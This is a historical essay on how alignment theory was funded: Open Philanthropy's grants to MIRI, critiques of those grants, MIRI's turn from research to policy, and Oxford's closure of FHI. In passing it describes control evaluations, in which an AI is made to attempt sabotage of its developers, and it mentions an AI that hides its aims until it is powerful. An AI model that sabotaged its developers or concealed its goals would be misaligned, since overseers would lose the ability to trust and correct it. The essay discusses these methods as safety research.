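Open Philanthropy decided against the larger sum after reviewing five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Four were about degrees of belief in mathematical statements, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. The technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI had not yet written up one of the five results, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey,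 the programme officer for AI risk, assessed that result, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety.

Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to AI capable of transforming society.

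The review did not cover the tiling agents and corrigibility papers. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra researcher would add, so it had asked for results from newer staff, and it preferred to avoid older work on which Christiano might have collaborated. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research, but Open Philanthropy also had no good way to find out if the research was better than it looked.

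Open Philanthropy had so far based its decision mainly on its assessment of the work, but reputation had more to do with the amount. It thought it could justify anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and had deterred some from working on it because they feared being associated with MIRI.

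Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, because MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when few others were interested, its unusual views added variety to the field, and the advisers might be wrong. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

### Dewey's assessment

Open Philanthropy had put off explaining its reasoning in detail, and in 2017 Dewey explained his own. He discussed only highly reliable agent design and warned that colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of his reasoning.

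Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for the research. The version he found most convincing went as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
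3. Even minor mistakes in the design could make a system catastrophically misaligned.
4. To avoid a catastrophe, developers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing.

He saw this as an argument for basic science. Maxwell, Einstein and Turing had started out dissatisfied with existing explanations, and had discovered things of great practical importance that nobody could have predicted. Dewey agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were inadequate. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they can describe what it is doing well enough to be confident it is aligned, which comes close to accepting the demanding criteria. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce such a description.

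Dewey's first technical doubt was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The obvious candidates for such a case were Solomonoff's account of prediction and AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses it to choose actions. He expected that if this approach was going to help with advanced AI, some early result would be useful for existing systems, especially if advanced systems were going to resemble them.

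He also thought it would be extremely hard to connect such axioms to modern machine learning. Any version simple enough to run might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even if someone could describe a neural network as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's method, that might not help anyone understand how the network works or why it fails.

Soares replied publicly that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He pointed instead to Shannon, Turing and to Bayes, whose theory of probability helps people design and justify machine learning methods. He also denied that MIRI wanted AI software to be bug-free or proved safe. MIRI was concerned about small early choices that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character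 instead of recording its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws. Soares expected better theory to help with many kinds of failure at once rather than fix one particular fault. That is a reasonable hope for basic research, but it gives a funder little to check while the work is under way.

Dewey's other main reason for doubt was that the research had few strong supporters among AI researchers. He didn't think this was just because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. The reviewers had understood the papers and praised some of them. Other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility and how to specify values, had also attracted academics, including Russell's group at Berkeley.

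Dewey admitted that MIRI's decision theory was an awkward parallel to agent design. He thought the decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely told him so, yet most philosophers took little notice. He blamed their lack of interest on social factors and poor communication. He didn't make the same allowance for agent design because he had no comparable evidence that it was good.

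Because of these doubts, Dewey gave the theory, once mature, about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He then halved this to about 10 per cent because other research might make the theory unnecessary.

He instead favoured training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If people would endorse each step in a system's reasoning, it could reach a very harmful decision only through steps they endorsed. The system wouldn't need a perfect understanding of human values. Christiano had argued that even a vague one would include the facts that people don't want to be killed and do want the system to ask before acting, and that this would keep it close enough to the right behaviour for people to correct it. Developers might also train the system to recognize unfamiliar situations and consult people more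 often in them.

Dewey expected that if a lack of theory turned out to be dangerous, some of the resulting problems would appear in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. He accepted that this wouldn't work for an AI that hides its aims until it is powerful, which was the case MIRI cared about most.

Dewey thought a 10 per cent chance of significant help was enough reason for the research to continue. Few other funders were likely to support it, and MIRI could use more money immediately. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and research that AI researchers didn't admire would attract fewer such people. Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

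In this last argument, the standing of agent foundations among AI researchers matters in itself. A funder who was sure that those researchers had misjudged the field would still have to accept the argument, because it depends only on what the researchers believed. The argument can also become self-fulfilling, since a programme that can't grow trains fewer people who might persuade other researchers.

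### One enthusiastic review and the larger grants

Open Philanthropy soon gave MIRI much more. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, five-sixths of the annual sum it had refused in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy, the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. It had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it was less worried that a large one would look like too strong an endorsement.

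Open Philanthropy changed its mind because of the result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. The later review was a judgement about the mathematics, but Open Philanthropy gave it so much weight because of who had written it. The reviewer's argument is hard to separate from the reviewer's standing here, and perhaps this is always so when a funder can't evaluate the research itself.

Open Philanthropy then made two further grants for general support:

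| Year | Amount | Period | Average per year | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million | Review of five results, MIRI's early role, signalling |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million | One very positive expert review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million | Pooled judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million | Pooled judgements of a committee |

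The four grants add up to $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave no new argument about the research for the last two, made in 2019 and 2020. Both times it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and that a committee's combined judgements had determined the amount. Of the 2020 grant, $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, and $6.24 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year for two years. That annual amount was about 60 per cent of its expected budget and almost nine times what Open Philanthropy had given it in 2016.

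Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest supporter, was giving it more money than ever in 2020, the year the institute began to scale back its alignment research. These grants count against the view that theory declined because it lost its backers. The money wasn't only for agent foundations, since MIRI also had engineering projects, but Open Philanthropy had not abandoned the institute's theorists.

Sandberg's final report on FHI describes Open Philanthropy as ultimately the institute's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI never spent a large part of the second grant because the university restricted its hiring.

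### Ngo's charge of deference to prestige

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, argued in 2026 that MIRI's share of the field's money mattered more than the amount it received. By his figures, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. MIRI therefore received about 9 per cent of the combined total, and OpenAI about 69 per cent.

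The figure for MIRI matches Open Philanthropy's records. The OpenAI grant also covered three years, so OpenAI received eight times as much as MIRI per year, too. But this one grant accounts for most of the imbalance, and without it MIRI's share would have been 27 per cent. The grant was also unusual because it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy was partly buying influence over a company, which it had no need to do at MIRI.

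Ngo also pointed out that Russell's new centre at Berkeley had received about ten times as much as MIRI in 2016. But the Berkeley grant was for five years and MIRI's was for one, so the centre received only roughly twice as much per year.

Ngo attributed the pattern to prestige. He said Karnofsky had underestimated AI risk for eight years because he paid too much attention to who endorsed it, and that when Karnofsky accepted the risk was real, he gave most of the money to prestigious institutions instead of to the people who had warned him. Ngo thought MIRI's foresight was strong evidence that it understood the problem. Open Philanthropy described its approach as hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes, and Ngo argued that any reasonable version of this would have meant funding MIRI lavishly. He accused Dewey of deferring to the taste of researchers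 who didn't yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field, its preferences also affected what people came to regard as alignment research.

Good evidence supports part of this charge. Open Philanthropy based the size of the first grant partly on what it would signal. Dewey counted the research's unpopularity as a reason not to expand it. A single eminent reviewer then helped raise MIRI's annual funding by 150 per cent, soon after Karnofsky had decided to rely less on endorsements.

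Dewey relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers when he judged that AI researchers' lack of interest was meaningful. Those advisers did take alignment seriously, so it is unfair to say that the funder simply deferred to people who ignored the risk. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI but was working on a different approach. Someone who notices a problem early has not necessarily found the right way to solve it. Karnofsky had been put off in earlier years by MIRI's apparent belief that it might build a general AI itself, well ahead of everyone else. Ngo also described the first grant as, to a significant extent, payment for MIRI's cooperation with the review, though Open Philanthropy had said that this reason wouldn't have justified the full amount.

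When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two of its advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties suggest that trust among a small group of friends and colleagues, as well as public prestige, influenced which research looked promising, though they don't make the advisers' criticisms of agent foundations wrong.

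MIRI's clearest loss was the larger grant it didn't get in 2016. Four to six more theorists would have been a big addition to a small team, and they might have produced more results or attracted more recruits. But the delay lasted only about a year, because the 2017 grant made up most of the difference in annual funding. Ngo's argument about relative size is stronger. MIRI could grow every year and still become less important to newcomers if other kinds of alignment research grew much faster.

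### Withdrawals in 2024 and the other donors

Open Philanthropy stopped funding several areas in 2024. People close to some of the affected groups complained that the change went further than the announcement suggested. They said an organization could now lose all its funding for being associated with certain subjects, such as possible AI sentience, and that hardly any of the field's founders could still get a grant for the work they thought most important. They attributed this to Moskovitz's concern for his reputation and political relationships, not to anyone's assessment of the research.

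Others answered that Open Philanthropy was by then making relatively few technical safety grants of any kind, and that many early alignment researchers had jobs at AI companies and no longer needed its money. Much of the evidence on both sides came from private conversations. If the complaints were accurate, theorists had lost standing for reasons unrelated to their arguments. But this happened more than three years after MIRI began to wind down its alignment research, so it can't explain that decision. At most, it made support elsewhere harder for theorists to find.

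The withdrawal did not lead to a lasting break with MIRI. In 2026 MIRI reported $10 million from Moskovitz, more than any of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to the institute, though MIRI had turned to policy by then.

Theorists could also apply to smaller funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival and distributes much of Tallinn's giving. Competition for such money may have been strong. Critics of Open Philanthropy noted that two prominent groups, Christiano's Alignment Research Center and the AI evaluator METR, mostly avoided its grants because of conflicts of interest, and so took a large share of other donors' money. Some government programmes now also fund theory.

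### Theory in the 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if enough good proposals arrived. The $40 million was nearly three times the total of Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI. Of the 21 research areas listed, Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund eight, and said that proposals in three would have to meet a high bar.

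Seven of the eight starred areas were experimental work on current models. One of the seven was control evaluations, in which one team makes an AI try to sabotage its developers and another team tries to get useful work out of it without letting the sabotage succeed. The power company in the earlier example used this sort of evidence for its safety case.

The other starred area was more theoretical and dealt with a weakness in that safety case. To lower the upper limit on its agent's sabotage rate from 0.75 per cent to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without sabotage, rather than 400. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to estimate such small probabilities from the network's internal activity instead. The researchers could check their methods on events that were rare but common enough to count directly.

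Another theoretical area, marked with neither a star nor a dagger, was the study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. With a good theory of them, the power company might be able to tell whether its agent was more likely to want to keep the grid running or to be waiting for a chance to misbehave. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a detailed guide for applicants, asked theorists in this area to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic conditions and to check their claims against real neural networks. It advised them to answer questions about current models by experiment wherever possible. MIRI would have had difficulty meeting these conditions with much of its old agenda.

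Research on the nature of agency, which is closest to agent foundations, came under conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, an area marked with a dagger. Open Philanthropy described this area as having "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It said it might support research on agency, but that progress had been extremely difficult and remote from real AI systems. New plans for aligning superintelligence were also marked with a dagger.

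Yet Open Philanthropy hadn't rejected the aim behind the demanding criteria. It expected many current safety methods to fail once AI could completely outsmart people, and it didn't think engineering alone would solve this. It wanted "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems" that would let people estimate how far to trust a system as it became more capable. Its examples were nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of well-tested theories and not simply because of trial and error. But it suggested that people might get this kind of assurance without understanding every detail of a particular model.

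Open Philanthropy gave agency research low priority partly because it thought the work was unlikely to succeed. Another reason it gave was that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, a difficulty it had also faced with MIRI's papers nine years earlier. It acknowledged that its list of 21 areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A promising theoretical proposal could therefore be turned down because nobody at the funder could recognize its merits.

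## Why MIRI ended its own alignment research

Open Philanthropy was covering about 60 per cent of MIRI's budget when the institute began to wind down its alignment research, so a shortage of money didn't force the decision. MIRI's leaders publicly explained almost every step between 2017 and 2024, usually mentioning shorter timelines. They were also disappointed with the research, and it takes some care to tell how much each reason mattered.

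### A second programme

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was more likely to arrive soon than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as some of the evidence. Within months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, using existing techniques and a great deal of computing power. AGI might therefore need fewer new conceptual breakthroughs than MIRI had assumed. The change in MIRI's view was moderate. Its researchers disagreed with one another, and between them they still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

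Shorter timelines favoured research that would pay off sooner. They also made it likelier that AGI would have features in common with existing machine learning. MIRI decided to explore some new directions, to keep that work private at least until late 2017, and to hire software engineers. Soares expected less from the published research as a result. He scored its progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable):

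| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learners that are part of the world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust in successors | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerance of error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Soares's predictions accounted for how many hours MIRI would spend on each area and how easy he thought progress would be. MIRI therefore expected its theoretical output to fall, partly by choice, months before an enthusiastic review led Open Philanthropy to increase MIRI's funding. The bottom two rows cover how to build an AI that accepts correction and how to give it good goals. By Soares's own scores, work on both had gone badly even in the best years for theory.

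When its timelines shortened, MIRI cut back its agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, which it had started only the year before, and did not take up prosaic alignment. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) called the agenda's problems highly important but "less obviously tractable" than the organization's other research.

In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) said it thought the first developers of AGI would need to give a reasonable account of what all the advanced computation in their system was doing, much as a security engineer can explain simply why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses. They would also have to state and check every basic assumption behind that account, and change the system only in ways that kept it understandable. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI would take years to make safe if developers started only after building them, so it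 thought the field had to choose designs that people could understand from an early stage.

This very full statement of the demanding criteria explains why MIRI wanted a different way of building AI and not just better tests for the usual kind. MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them engineers, and to raise its budget from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It grew much faster than planned, and its 2019 budget was around $6 million.

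### Research in private

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new programme in general terms. Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start, though it didn't expect to match existing methods for speed or convenience. The programme grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic.

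Agent foundations continued alongside this work. Soares thought the two programmes had the same purpose, which he called deconfusion and which meant making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten he couldn't understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because later mathematicians had supplied the concepts. He thought people were still confused in this way about words like "optimization". The practical attraction of the new programme was that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to it, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

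In the same post, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. It mainly worried that a theory of alignment might also help people build dangerous AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates the largest and smallest values a result could have. Programmers can use it to find how big an error might be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster, so results like it would be safe to publish widely. Probability theory, however, was central to the invention of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its discoveries would resemble.

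Another reason was that the researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet checked, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which contained hundreds of pages on electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and Soares's point was that most scientists could safely wait for those.

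Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from outside, and people outside MIRI could no longer build on its results as they appeared. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment but did not expect to reduce most of the other drawbacks. He accepted them because MIRI was no longer trying to influence the wider field, which he thought plenty of others were doing, and because money was less scarce than it had been.

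At first the policy doesn't seem to have cost MIRI much money, since Open Philanthropy's grants in 2019 and 2020 were larger per year than before. It may have hurt the research more. Abram Demski of the agent foundations team wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it down significantly. Some of his colleagues believed the opposite. Demski also found it hard to see how secret work would ever do any good. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if they discovered something good enough, but he wasn't clear on what.

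The policy also limited what newcomers could learn. Soares reported in 2018 that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem while working on the new ideas. He promised a paper "eventually" and said that he no longer put much time into writing papers. Students choosing a subject that year could read experimental alignment work in full, but not the research that MIRI's leaders found most exciting. If MIRI lost standing among researchers after 2018, that was partly the result of its own choice, and its income was rising at the time.

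### The failure of the new programme

By December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares didn't know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried out the plan badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Some staff still hoped to rescue the project by finding the cause. An outside mathematician might have been able to help, but MIRI had kept the technical details private.

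He did explain that MIRI wouldn't wait for an answer because the field had a deadline, and a project too slow to meet it was worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded. The judgement that this project was too slow depended on both how far off AGI was and how difficult alignment had turned out to be. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other people's proposals than before, and they warned that whatever they tried next was unlikely to resemble the work popular elsewhere. Some staff left, while others tried to save parts of the programme or moved on to new experiments.

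The project that failed in 2020 was the one MIRI began in 2017, not agent foundations. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told readers that it had made less concrete progress than expected on the newer research, and that it was scaling that work back and looking for approaches with better odds. The two pieces of public work that MIRI found most interesting that year were theoretical. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as dependent on how someone chooses to describe the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

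In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan and argued with other alignment researchers. Individuals followed their own ideas, but none looked promising enough for the leadership to concentrate on. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation was "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2022 he published a mock strategy announcement known as "Death with Dignity", which some readers took to mean he was giving up. MIRI also became more open about its general views in this period, because its staff were less sure which path was best and thought that candid discussion across the field would improve the odds.

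### Policy first

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced a new strategy. MIRI would promote an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research, though research would probably be the lowest priority. Harlan Stewart, who revived the institute's newsletter that spring, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop.

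The events of 2023 contributed a lot to both changes. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more likely that developers could reach AGI with few or no new ideas. The public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium was the most viewed page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday.

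MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52.

Bourgon's announcement included a dissent from a MIRI staff member, who agreed that MIRI could help to get effective regulation in the short term but thought its real advantage over the medium and long term was in research. The dissenter wanted a different kind of research from the one MIRI was known for. They thought MIRI should hire more people to do experiments and produce technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. MIRI's experience with agent foundations could supply some of the theory. The dissenter also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists than from hoping for major regulation within three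 years.

In the strategy, MIRI still promised to continue its existing alignment programmes. Five months later it announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI praised the team's work and said that senior staff had considered alternatives, including giving the team a new focus or letting it become an independent group under MIRI's legal and administrative umbrella, with its own restricted funds. The second arrangement would presumably have cost MIRI little, but its leaders decided that a separation made more sense.

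On 8 August, Demski said he had been out of work for a little over a month as a result of the decision. The discussions that led to it had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications then took up more. He hadn't found funding, so he opened an account on Patreon, a website where members of the public can pay someone monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred many small supporters to repeatedly justifying his work in grant applications. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier to make up a salary.

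He intended to continue the same research anyway. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him this was better than switching to something else. His main subject was still the tiling problem, which he now described more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. An answer might also show when people would be justified in trusting an AI.

### MIRI's money since then

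MIRI's spending fell by about 30 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and it has since risen again.

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.7 million | Agent foundations |
| 2017 | $1.9 million | Agent foundations and the first work on the new programme |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Mostly private research, much of it engineering |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Building policy and communications teams |
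| 2025 | $7.1 million (estimated) | Policy and communications, including a bestselling book |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | Policy and communications |

At the end of 2024 MIRI didn't know how many donors to alignment research would also fund political work. By the end of 2025 its reserves had fallen from $16 million to about $10 million, and it held its first fundraiser in six years. It raised a record $3.4 million, but this was only 57 per cent of its target. Later gifts from Moskovitz and an anonymous donor more than covered the shortfall, and MIRI said the gifts would let it hire with much more confidence.

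MIRI's projection for 2026 allots $3.2 million to public outreach, $2.6 million to running the organization and $2.3 million to research. Most of the research money is for governance, including work on how governments could monitor AI chips and enforce a halt. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, reported six new papers by the governance team for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. MIRI still does technical alignment research, but only as a small part of its work. It plans to spend slightly more in 2026 than it did in 2020, when its research team was largest, so it has not shrunk despite giving up most of its alignment research.

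### Time and confidence

Some people see MIRI's decision to end its alignment research as evidence against that research. MIRI's leaders knew agent foundations as well as anyone, had wanted it to succeed, and could afford to continue. If they no longer thought it was worth funding, these people argue, outsiders should probably think less of it too.

MIRI said it stopped because the work would take too long, which could be true even if the work was good. In 2017 its staff thought there was a good chance that AGI was still at least 18 years away, and by 2023 their median estimate was nine years. If a usable theory needed another 12 years, the shorter timelines could explain the decision. But if the theory needed another 40, it would have been too slow on either estimate, and the important discovery would have been how hard the work was. Without an estimate of how long the theory would take,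 nobody can say how much of the decision was due to shorter timelines.

There is also evidence that timelines weren't the whole reason. MIRI now campaigns for a halt that could last for decades, which might give slow research time to succeed. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organization that wanted a pause wouldn't at least sponsor research on problems that would need solving during it. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, answered that the leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular", though he thought it was good that the research existed. He added that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work. Its leaders had therefore ranked agent foundations below at least some alternatives, which a general shortage of time doesn't explain.

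Soares and Yudkowsky's other views help explain why MIRI ended its own alignment research. By 2024 both thought that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to make humans smarter first, perhaps by copying brains into computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. Someone who believes this will expect little from a handful of present-day theorists, even given decades. The critics are right to the extent that this is a loss of confidence in the programme.

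But MIRI kept the demanding criteria. The halt it proposed in 2024 would last until humanity's "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena" had drastically changed. MIRI had once wanted to meet the criteria through its own research, and it now wanted governments to enforce them as a condition for lifting the halt.

The failure of MIRI's engineering programme in 2020 is a more serious problem for the criteria than the departure of the agent foundations team, because the programme was meant to find a kind of AI that developers could understand well enough to meet those criteria. If no such alternative to gradient descent is found in time, developers will have to understand trained neural networks equally well, and MIRI considered those too opaque. But the attempt was small and lasted about four years, and Soares couldn't say whether the theory was at fault, so it shows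 only that one group failed to find an alternative quickly.

MIRI's decision is also weak evidence about theoretical research that MIRI wasn't doing. One alignment researcher agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that MIRI's own line of work probably wouldn't yield much, but remained optimistic about several others, including singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. Opinion within MIRI varied too. An employee who looked back on its projects more recently thought agent foundations had been an obvious success, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of what an agent is. The same employee thought the later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

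Of the possible kinds of lost standing, a loss of confidence within MIRI fits the record best. Money came in throughout, and MIRI's own policy partly caused the damage to its recruitment and outside influence. The two people who lost confidence were also the team's sponsors, so their opinion decided whether its members had jobs. For the theorists, this had much the same effect as losing a funder. Several of them sought money for a shared home through a new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which received a relatively small amount from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

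## How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The University of Oxford and its Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI and controlled its hiring, decided to close the institute. MIRI's theorists, by contrast, lost their posts when their own sponsors gave up on the programme. Because FHI still had money and well-known researchers, its closure is the clearer case of an organization losing its institutional support.

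### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from raising funds and hiring. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter-length history of the institute, dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that it shocked staff. The Faculty sometimes relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but only briefly.

FHI had deliberately hired people for two or three years at a time because, as Sandberg explains, it is almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford. It extended only about 30 per cent of first contracts. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but it depended on steady hiring. An institute with permanent staff might have outlasted the hiring freeze, but at FHI's rate of extension, an institute of 40 that stopped hiring would have roughly a dozen people left after three years. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits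 that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted a computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Explanations for the closure

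Oxford has said little about its reasons. It told *Daily Nous*, a philosophy news site, that the decision had been difficult and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Readers copied that statement into a LessWrong discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied only that it had decided to close FHI after one of its regular reviews of how it organizes research. The only specific reason on record is a lack of administrative capacity, which Bostrom says the university gave him.

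FHI's staff blamed the Faculty. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and reports that FHI once had to read and write 308 emails before it could spend a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for Jan Kulveit's team at FHI to forecast the spread of COVID-19 worldwide, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept. *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, in the *Oxford Times*, quotes a statement in which Bostrom complained of "a pressure to conform." He pointed out that by then most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, although a philosophy faculty was in charge of them.

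Sandberg also admits that FHI was partly at fault. It neglected university politics and misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also kept some of the informal habits of a very small group after it had grown much larger. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole. The fish could either stay there, exposed to predators, or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

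Ough's reporting supports both complaints. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped run FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and once they forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a guest, so the Faculty kept paying for it. Several staff members said that relations worsened after a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which apparently annoyed the university.

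In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. They did none of these, partly because they valued the Oxford connection. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

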